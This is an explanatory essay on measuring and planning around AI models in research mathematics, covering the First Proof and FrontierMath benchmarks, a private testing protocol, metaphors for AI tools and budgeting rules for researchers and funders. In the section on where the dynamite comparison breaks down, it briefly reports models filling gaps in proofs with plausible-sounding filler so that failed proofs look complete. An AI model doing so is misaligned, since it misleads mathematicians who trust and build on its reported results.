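| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 of 10 | 0% to 28% |

The last column contains the success rates that are reasonably compatible with each result, if the ten problems are a random sample from a large pool. A system that solves *k* of *n* problems has an interval made up of every rate *p* for which

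*|k/n − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).*

The share of problems an assistant solves in a test typically differs from its true success rate, *p*, by about √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *n* is the number of problems. If GPT-6 Astra solves seven out of ten, the 95% confidence interval for its true rate runs from about 40% to 89%. Narrowing that to about ten percentage points either side would take around 80 problems.

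Ten problems are enough to detect a very large difference between two systems. ProofCouncil passed nine problems that Humanize failed. If the two were equally good, all nine differences would favour the same system less than 1% of the time. But the gap between ProofCouncil and GPT-6 Astra could come from only two problems, and a gap that small could easily be luck.

Progress between batches is just as hard to measure. First Proof (2026) announced that ProofCouncil and OpenAI's model each solved two more problems in October than in the previous batch, counting ProofCouncil's unanswered problem as solved. A system with a constant 60% chance of solving each problem would solve at least two more in the second batch about a quarter of the time. Other tests leave little doubt that models improved over those months, but this comparison adds little evidence. Pooling the batches would give a larger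 sample, but *From Solvers to Research* advises against it because both the problems and the scoring changed.

The interval also accounts only for chance in which problems were drawn, but First Proof's problems are not a random sample. For the second batch, the organisers balanced fields and difficulty, required a short proof, and tested candidate problems on weaker models. They dropped two candidates after this check, and the weaker models solved none of the final ten. A mathematician's everyday lemmas may be easier than these problems. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) instead draws problems at random from OpenConjecture, a collection of conjectures by human mathematicians. This prevents the selector's taste from affecting which problems are drawn, though the collection may still favour some fields.

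The October results also suggest that general benchmark scores may be a poor guide to performance in research mathematics. In May, Epoch AI had found that models with downloadable weights were about four months behind the leading ones across general benchmarks. But reviewers judged Humanize, which uses such a model, generally less capable than GPT-5.2 Pro, which was ten months old. Humanize was the only such system tested, so the fault could lie in its harness rather than its model. Harnesses matter a great deal. GPT-6 Astra passed seven problems alone, nine with one harness and four with another.

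### FrontierMath: Open Problems

First Proof needs dozens of experts to grade each batch. Epoch AI avoided this by choosing open problems whose solutions a computer program can check. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* announcement describes a pilot set of 14, contributed by mathematicians who would like to see them solved and sorted by how significant a solution would be:

| Tier | Example |
|---|---|
| Moderately interesting | Build graphs showing that a certain Ramsey number is greater than 4*n* − 2 |
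| Solid result | Build certain surfaces with as many singular points as one likes |
| Major advance | Find a polynomial of degree 23 whose roots have the symmetries of a particular group, M₂₃ |
| Breakthrough | Find an algorithm that decides whether a knot has unknotting number one |

Checking the polynomial is quick, but no known technique can find it. Some problems ask for a construction for every whole number. For these, the model must supply an algorithm, which Epoch AI tests on numbers for which nobody has a construction. An algorithm that works on those numbers probably works in general, though passing the test doesn't prove that it does.

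Epoch AI first tried GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think. Both could generally solve warm-up versions with known solutions, but neither made much progress on the real problems. They sometimes kept trying to optimise numerically when a new idea was probably needed, or identified the problem as open and stopped.

By July, models had made significant discoveries outside the benchmark, and Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* gives it a new purpose, which is to supply a "denominator" so that people can see how common such discoveries are among problems of real interest. Mathematicians, chiefly the benchmark's editorial board, judge how significant the problems are.

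A model's score on this set still can't be read like an ordinary test score. Epoch AI removes each problem once someone solves it, because a later model could look up the solution, so models released months apart may face different problems. Some of the problems may also be unsolvable. Epoch AI aimed for at least an 80% chance that each could be solved, and if the chance were exactly 80%, about three of the 14 would be expected to have no solution.

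There is little reason to expect models to solve the problems in order of tier, because the tiers measure how much mathematicians would value a solution, and significance did not noticeably lower the success rate in OpenAI's October release. The contributors also guessed how long the best-qualified mathematician would need for a 50% chance of success. Their guesses ranged from one week to ten years, but many warned that these might be no better than noise. Even First Proof's times, which mostly describe work people had done, were a weak guide to models' success.

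A few early solutions could not confirm the order either. If four of the 14 problems are in the lowest tier, the first solution would come from that tier 29% of the time by luck alone. The first three would all come from it only about 1% of the time, so luck would be a poor explanation for that result.

Automatic checking also excludes a lot of mathematics. Epoch AI acknowledges that its problems are relatively concrete and may not require theory building. Epoch AI also leaves out searches for counterexamples to conjectures that mathematicians generally believe, since a model can't find a counterexample that doesn't exist. That rule is sensible, but it would have excluded the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, one of AI's best-known successes, even though a computer can easily check it.

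Epoch AI also listed in advance the reasons it might discount a success. A person may have supplied the main idea, an overlooked paper may already contain most of the solution, or a company may have used a month of supercomputer time on a plain search. The checking program might also accept an answer that misses the point of the problem. Publishing this list makes it harder to invent excuses after a model succeeds.

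### A protocol for users

Most mathematicians need to know what a model can do for them, not how good it is at mathematics in general, and a small private test can show this better than a public benchmark. The best test problems are lemmas from their own field that they have proved but not posted. They can grade the model's proofs faster than an outside referee could, because they already know where the difficulty lies.

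Few people have many such lemmas, as First Proof's organisers found. A research group can pool its lemmas, or a user can build the test gradually by giving the model each new lemma that comes up and recording the result. The user needs to decide whether a lemma counts before seeing the model's answer. Checking whether the company stores the questions also helps, since a problem that ends up in training data is useless for testing the next model. First Proof ran its preliminary tests for the second batch through a service that promised not to keep the questions.

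Every problem on the fixed list should count, including those the model fails to answer for technical reasons. ProofCouncil's score of "six or seven" shows why testers should decide in advance how to treat such faults. Users get better at writing prompts with practice, so a fixed list can seem unfair to the model unless they first practise on a separate set of problems and then freeze the prompt.

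Repeated runs take more work, mainly because someone has to read the extra proofs. To estimate an average success rate, it is better to spend that effort on new problems, because one attempt at each of 60 problems gives a more precise estimate than three attempts at each of 20. Repeating a handful of problems is enough to get a rough idea of whether it is worth trying again after a failure. The runs themselves can be cheap. GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions in October cost $36 in total, while ProofCouncil's run cost $1,888, which would have paid for 52 such sets.

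That comparison is possible only because First Proof recorded the costs. Users should also record the exact model and harness, and every hint they give. Since in practice they would guide the model, as Ryu did for 12 hours, they may also want to test it with hints. They can run each problem without help first, then give hints on the failures and report both results. The difference between the two results shows how much the user's own work contributes.

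Routine tasks also belong in the test, because strong models still get some of them wrong, even now that models prove major theorems. In October, referees judged the citations adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions. Other routine tasks include copying a definition exactly, computing small cases and finding the page on which a known lemma appears. Many of these have definite answers, so a program can mark them.

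The score should also reward a model for admitting failure. First Proof's third batch introduced negative marks for this reason, and Siege left some problems unanswered. Suppose a correct proof earns 1 point, no answer earns 0 and a wrong proof loses *c* points. Submitting a proof that has a chance *p* of being right then earns

*p − c(1 − p)*

points on average, which is positive only if *p* is greater than *c*/(1 + *c*).

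The choice of *c*, the penalty for a wrong answer, can change which tool wins. If *c* is 1, a tool that gets seven problems right and three wrong scores 4, while one that gets five right and declines the rest scores 5. If *c* is 1/4, the first tool scores 6.25 and wins. Users can work out *c* from the time they stand to lose or gain. Someone who loses one day to a wrong proof and gains four from a correct one would set *c* at 1/4, and would want to see any proof with more than a 20% chance of being right. Users can also include some lemmas altered to make them false, to check whether the model claims to prove them.

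A test along these lines might look like this:

| Part | Problems | Runs of each | Marked by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lemmas from the user's field | 20 | 1 | The user |
| Five of those lemmas again | 5 | 2 | The user |
| Routine tasks | 20 | 1 | A program, where possible |
| Altered, false lemmas | 10 | 1 | The user, who looks for a claimed proof |

At GPT-6 Astra's October price, the 60 runs would cost about $216, and the user would have 30 proofs to read. If the model solved 14 of the 20 lemmas, the interval for its success rate would run from 48% to 85%, which is wide but enough to distinguish a tool that solves most of the user's lemmas from one that solves hardly any. The results for each part should stay separate, because combining them would again produce a misleading average.

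The test also needs repeating when the model changes. First Proof publishes its problems after each batch, so it has to collect new ones for the next, which is due in the first half of January 2027. A user who keeps the list private can give the same problems to the next model and compare the results problem by problem, so neither model has an easier set.

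## The comparison with dynamite, and planning research around such a tool

A private test gives a mathematician a rough success rate for one model on one kind of problem, but it doesn't settle what to attempt with the model. People sometimes approach that question by comparing AI with a familiar tool, such as dynamite. On this view, AI breaks some obstacles that nobody could get past before, but it is little use for delicate work, and its effect depends on the problem, as dynamite's depends on the rock. It also makes some projects worth attempting that nobody would have started with hand tools. Some of these four claims hold up much better than others.

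### How well dynamite fits

Like dynamite, AI is powerful against some obstacles. The Riemann hypothesis had withstood 167 years of work by hand. But while an engineer can move more rock with a bigger charge, spending more on AI models helps surprisingly little. On the OEIS conjectures, each tenfold increase in spending raised the share settled by only about ten percentage points.

The claim about delicate work quickly became outdated. Roytburg (2026), in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*, reports that in July Kevin Buzzard thought a delicate 150-page proof was out of the models' reach. The October proof about the zeta function is 199 pages long and has a version in Lean, where a single wrong step would stop it from compiling. If "delicate" means long and intolerant of mistakes, models can now do delicate work, at least with a proof checker. They are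 probably still weaker at other kinds of delicate work, such as choosing a definition that others will want to use or writing a proof that a colleague can follow.

As with dynamite and rock, an AI model's effect depends on the problem, and the same model can settle nearly half of one list of conjectures and none of another. Google DeepMind gave an AI research assistant to a small number of professional mathematicians, and *AI co-mathematician* (2026) reports that many of them used it successfully, some to make new discoveries, while others found it less effective for their work. An engineer can drill out a sample of the rock and choose the charge to suit it, but mathematicians know of no comparable test for an open problem, so they usually have to run the model to find out whether it will work.

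The claim about new projects fits best. The Paris mathematician Najib Idrissi (2026), in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, writes that he had years of notes on things that looked interesting "for later", and that models have helped him finally start on them. *What Remains Human in Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026) similarly says that AI can "lower the cost of curiosity" for mathematicians who stray slightly outside their specialism. dynomight prefers to compare easier proofs to cheaper batteries. If batteries cost 1% of what they do now, people would find uses for them that make no sense at today's prices, and might end up rebuilding the whole energy system.

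### Where the comparison breaks down

Unlike dynamite, AI tools can become much more powerful within months. By August, a newer model had settled more than three times as many of the OEIS conjectures as DeepMind's agent had earlier in the year. A mathematician who had learned in spring which conjectures AI could not settle would have been wrong about many of them by the end of summer.

Failure is also harder to spot in a proof than in blasting. After a failed blast the rock is still there, but a failed proof can look complete. In Roytburg's article, Buzzard complains that models fill the gaps in an argument with plausible-sounding filler. Other people may then build on the result. For example, Leech and colleagues point out that OpenAI's October proof about polynomial equations with solutions in fractions depends on two other new results from the same release. If each of the three papers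 had a 5% chance of a serious error, the chance of a serious error in at least one would be 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%.

Finally, unlike dynamite, AI can explain things to the person using it. In *Mathematicians*, the topologist Michael Freedman (2026) tells colleagues to let AI teach them everything it can about a problem and its context. He finds these conversations "often eye-opening" about how much existing mathematics might bear on a question. A model can be useful in this way even when it fails to prove a theorem.

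### Miners, shovels and doping

*On AI and Progress in Mathematics* (2026) uses a related metaphor of a mathematical mine, in which results are diamonds, proofs are the tunnels that lead to them, and the AI is the miner. The miner's energy is limited because all mathematicians share the available computing power. A mathematician can either supervise the miner or go into the mine alone, looking for mathematics that the AI can't yet reach. The papers from this solitary work are new maps, which can later become part of the miner's training.

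Comparing AI to a miner with maps is better than comparing it to dynamite, because a miner searches for a route, whereas dynamite has to be put in the right place, and a miner can improve with better maps. But a jeweller doesn't need the tunnel a diamond came from, whereas mathematicians often value the methods in a proof more than the result. Many papers already assume the Riemann hypothesis, for example, so much of what mathematicians hope to gain from a proof is new methods.

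In Quanta Magazine, Tao makes a more modest comparison, to one worker with a shovel and another with a pickaxe who together can bore a tunnel. This fits the many projects in which a model suggests steps, a program does the calculations and a mathematician decides what to keep. Unevenness is less of a problem in such a group, since only one member needs to be good at each task.

Comparisons with people go out of date even faster. *Terence Tao*, a page on OpenAI's forum (Nicholson, 2026), quotes Tao as saying in September 2024 that working with one of the company's models was like advising "a mediocre, but not completely incompetent, graduate student". Eighteen months later he called current models "ready for primetime".

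Isabelle Gallagher, head of the French Mathematical Society, compares AI to doping. In *Slow Maths* (Gallagher, 2026), she describes mathematicians gradually handing more of their work to ChatGPT. They first asked it to check a bibliography or rephrase a paragraph, then to do a calculation, and then to work out which calculation to do. She blames a profession that already valued prizes and publication counts over the substance of the work. Her comparison explains why competition might make a mathematician feel forced to use AI even where it adds little, but it is of little use for judging which problems a model can solve.

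### Long lists and single problems

In May 2026, Litt drew a distinction that is more useful for planning than any of these pictures. AI works horizontally, trying long lists of problems from which someone picks out the few successes, while people work vertically on one chosen problem, sometimes for years.

OpenAI's October model solved or partly solved about 9.3% of the problems it attempted. At that rate, a list of 100 similar problems would yield about nine full or partial solutions, and almost certainly between four and 15. A mathematician who cares about only one of the 100 has a 91% chance of getting nothing. That mathematician and someone who tried the whole list would probably form opposite opinions of the same model, even though both had described their results accurately.

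The chance of solving at least one problem rises with the length of the list, from 62% with ten problems to 91% with 25. These figures assume that the problems are about as hard as OpenAI's and that the model's success on one is independent of its success on another.

Someone committed to a single problem can get part of this advantage. Freedman recommends turning a very hard problem into useful variants that can serve as stepping stones. If a mathematician writes down 20 variants and the model has a 9.3% chance of settling each one, it has an 86% chance of settling at least one. The 86% figure is optimistic, because whatever stops the model on one variant will often stop it on the others.

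It also matters whether a project needs all of its results or only one of them. Suppose a proof needs five lemmas and the model has a 70% chance of proving each. The chance of proving all five is only 17%. If instead there are five different routes to the theorem and each has a 20% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 67%. A plan with several alternative routes can therefore be much safer than one with a single chain of easier steps.

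The gap between horizontal and vertical work may close. By September, Litt took as a premise that AI would soon be superhuman at most or all aspects of mathematics. Two of the most famous results of the autumn, on the Navier–Stokes equations and the Riemann hypothesis, came from work on a single chosen problem. But Alpöge guided Claude through part of the Riemann proof, and OpenAI spent at least $15 million on computing for Navier–Stokes, more than a typical research group can spend on a problem it may not solve. If the success rate on ordinary lists of problems rose to 50%, any one chosen problem would have an even chance of being solved, and a mathematician would have much less reason to start with a list.

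### Why fast proofs speed up research less than expected

AI can often do in minutes what would have taken dynomight hours, yet dynomight reports being only about 50% more productive at "doing math". Doing mathematics also includes thinking of theorems, writing things down and reorganising them until they are clear, and AI is still bad at some of this. Similarly, a plane that flew ten times as fast would not make the whole trip from a flat in London to a friend's home in Rome nearly ten times faster, because the traveller would still have to get to the airport and wait.

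The effect is easy to calculate. If proving takes up a share *s* of a mathematician's time and AI makes it *k* times as fast, the amount of research done in a given time is multiplied by

*1/(1 − s + s/k).*

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. If proving takes a third of the time and becomes instant, the overall speedup is 1/(2/3), or 1.5, which is dynomight's gain of 50%. Someone who spent half the time on proofs and now does them three times as fast would gain the same amount, so we can't infer from the gain alone that dynomight used to spend a third of the time on proofs.

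Proofs are never quite instant anyway, because someone has to check them. The table shows how much this can cost if checking the AI's proofs takes a third as long as proving used to take:

| Share of time once spent on proofs | Gain if proofs are instant | Gain after checking |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 33% | 20% |
| One third | 50% | 29% |
| One half | 100% | 50% |
| Three quarters | 300% | 100% |

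If the mathematician also has to read many wrong proofs for every right one, checking them can take longer than proving the result without the tool.

For some research, the share in the left-hand column is close to zero. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, the mathematician David Bessis describes a theorem of his that he knew was true and would be straightforward to prove as soon as he conceived of it. The hard part was sensing that "something like" this theorem should exist and finding the concepts that made it easy to state, so a machine that proved theorems instantly would not have got him there any sooner.

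It might have helped afterwards, though. Bessis never wrote out the full proof, because it would have taken hundreds of pages of details. A model could perhaps write them today. Amdahl's law would not account for this, because it assumes that people do the same work as before, only faster. Writing out the proof would be new work that nobody previously thought worth the effort, like the new uses for cheap batteries.

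Speeding up one stage of research can also move the bottleneck to a later one, such as testing or checking. If AI helps a laboratory produce hypotheses twice as fast but experiments take just as long, untested hypotheses pile up and the laboratory learns little more than before.

Mathematics may have an advantage over the laboratory sciences here, because Lean can do much of the checking, while cell cultures take as long to grow as before. Understanding would then become the bottleneck. Aaronson knows of no direct practical use for any of the October results, but he has no doubt that mathematicians could do many new things with the ideas in the 372 papers if they understood them. That takes time, and dynomight suspects it limits how fast a person can do mathematics, however good AI becomes. Even so, dynomight thinks research that still involves a human brain could go much faster than it does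 now.

### A month on Conway's conjecture

Most accounts of AI solving open problems come from companies or mathematicians, but *How I Vibed a Proof of Conway’s Conjecture* (Abramov, 2026) is by a programmer who calls himself a "math noob". Dan Abramov wanted to see whether he could pick an open problem and have a model solve it without understanding the mathematics himself.

The problem he ended up with concerns surreal numbers, a number system invented by John Conway. It contains all the ordinary numbers and also infinite ones, such as ω, which is larger than every whole number. Some surreal numbers, the omnific integers, play the role of whole numbers. They include 3 and −5, but also ω and ω/2. In 1976 Conway conjectured that whenever *ab* = *cd* for omnific integers, there are omnific integers *e*, *f*, *g* and *h* with

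*a = ef, b = gh, c = eg and d = fh.*

In other words, the two products are the same four pieces in a different arrangement. For example, 12 × 35 = 20 × 21, and the pieces are 4, 3, 5 and 7. Ordinary whole numbers have this property because each one breaks down into primes in only one way. That argument fails for omnific integers, since one can keep halving ω forever.

Abramov picked surreal numbers because he found them beautiful, and he let Claude choose the problem by asking which open question in the field it found most appealing. Claude recommended Conway's conjecture because recent work by L'Innocente and Mantova had reduced it to a single question about infinite series. Before committing, Abramov asked whether the conjecture could be stated fairly concisely in Lean. He thought that without a short formal statement, he couldn't convince anyone to look at a proof.

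At first, he asked Claude which papers it needed, converted them to a format it could read easily, and told it to solve the conjecture or look for a counterexample. That did not work. The project took a month of his free time and what he calls a "boatload" of tokens, the pieces of text that AI companies charge for. He ended up with a proof in Lean that Conway was right.

No expert had to follow the argument to check the proof. Lean checked the steps, and the proof passed a set of automatic checks run by a registry called Palomar. The statement was the one part a computer could not confirm, so a few people who knew both Lean and the field read it and thought it was correct. The request for a short statement had made it readable.

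Abramov's month of vertical work succeeded, but it followed a horizontal step in which Claude looked across a whole field and picked a question that other people had recently brought closer to a solution. That step may have improved his odds more than anything he did later. His success is also very weak evidence of the next amateur's odds, because people who spend a month on a conjecture and make no progress rarely write a long post about it.

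### Planning rules

A researcher with a backlog of problems should try a model on all of them before committing to any one, and should spend only a little on each at first. Suppose the budget is $10,000 and the problems are like the OEIS conjectures. With a limit of $50 per problem, the researcher could try 200 problems, and Claude Opus 4.8 would settle about 60 of them at its rate of 30%. Raising the limit to $500 would increase the rate to about 40%, but the budget would cover only 20 problems, of which the model would settle about eight.

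When a model fails two or three times on the same problem, changing the question is usually better than trying again. GPT-6 Astra never solved most of Bloom's conjectures, even with several attempts. The failures are worth recording, with the date and the model's name, because the next model may succeed. On the OEIS list, waiting a few months helped more than any increase in budget.

Before a long attempt, the researcher should write down the exact statement and decide how to check a proof of it, as Abramov did. The plan also needs time for the checking. Idrissi gives a promising argument to two or three other models and asks them what is wrong with it, then reads it critically himself. Their objections often save him time, but he does not treat their agreement as proof that the argument is correct.

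Freedman thinks it makes little sense for researchers to clean up loose ends now that AI excels at this, and that they should concentrate on the hardest problems and push models until the models get stuck. If a model solves a problem outright, he writes, then the problem "was not hard enough". This standard is too strict for choosing problems, because nobody can tell beforehand which ones a model will solve, and some that models have solved were very hard for people. But finding where a model gets stuck is a good way to start, since it takes little effort and shows where human work is still needed.

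Supervisors have to worry about the model succeeding as well as failing. By the end of October, people and AI systems had solved a quarter of the conjectures on Bloom's list, all of which were open in August. A doctorate takes several years, and if a student's thesis depends on one famous, clearly stated problem, someone else could solve it in an afternoon. It is safer to choose an area with several connected questions, where someone else's solution to one would give the student new material.

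Freedman used to tell his students to work on the central problem of their field, because other people would have to read any progress they made. He also passes on a warning from the cryptographer Adi Shamir, who stopped working on P versus NP when he realised he had no way to tell working on it from doing nothing. A student on a hard problem therefore needs something to show along the way, such as a written record of which routes failed and why. Freedman's solution is a shared workspace in which AI would pass each person's ideas to anyone who could use them, and everyone would accept being scooped, which is easier for someone with a permanent job.

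Students also used to learn by tying up loose ends. Someone who has never struggled through a routine lemma will find it hard to notice when a model has skipped the difficult part of one. Supervisors can set some of this work without AI, as schools still teach arithmetic. Gallagher's rising doses are a useful checklist for the rest. Asking a model to fix a bibliography is unlikely to harm a student's education, but asking it which calculation to do hands over what a doctorate is meant to teach.

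Funders should expect to spend more on having people read proofs and less on having them find proofs. At First Proof's rate of about one and a half days per solution, carefully checking each of the 372 October results once would take one person 558 days, or about two and a half working years. The real figure is probably much higher, since many of the proofs are longer than First Proof's and no single person knows all the fields. The work would still cost little by a funding agency's standards, and Aaronson's argument suggests that much of the results' value depends on someone doing it. Litt fears that human understanding of mathematics could stall, even with AI that is superhuman at it, if universities and other institutions do not adapt.

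A grant for AI work on open problems should require a report on every problem attempted, so that the funder learns the success rate. The grant should also be short or be reviewed every few months, because a three-year plan from early 2026 would have set aside money for people to do things that models could do by the autumn.

Funders can also help decide what goes on the lists. AI companies choose many of the problems that their strongest models attempt, and the "top 500" list that Leech and colleagues used to judge the October results is an AI's ranking. Braverman (2026), in *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, argues that mathematicians make themselves spectators when they only ask what will happen to their field. After the October release, the Association for Human Mathematics complained that "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done". Aaronson reports that many people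 mocked this sentence. A funder could pay mathematicians in each field to draw up a list of the results they want, as Bloom did for the Erdős problems, and to say what they would do with each one.
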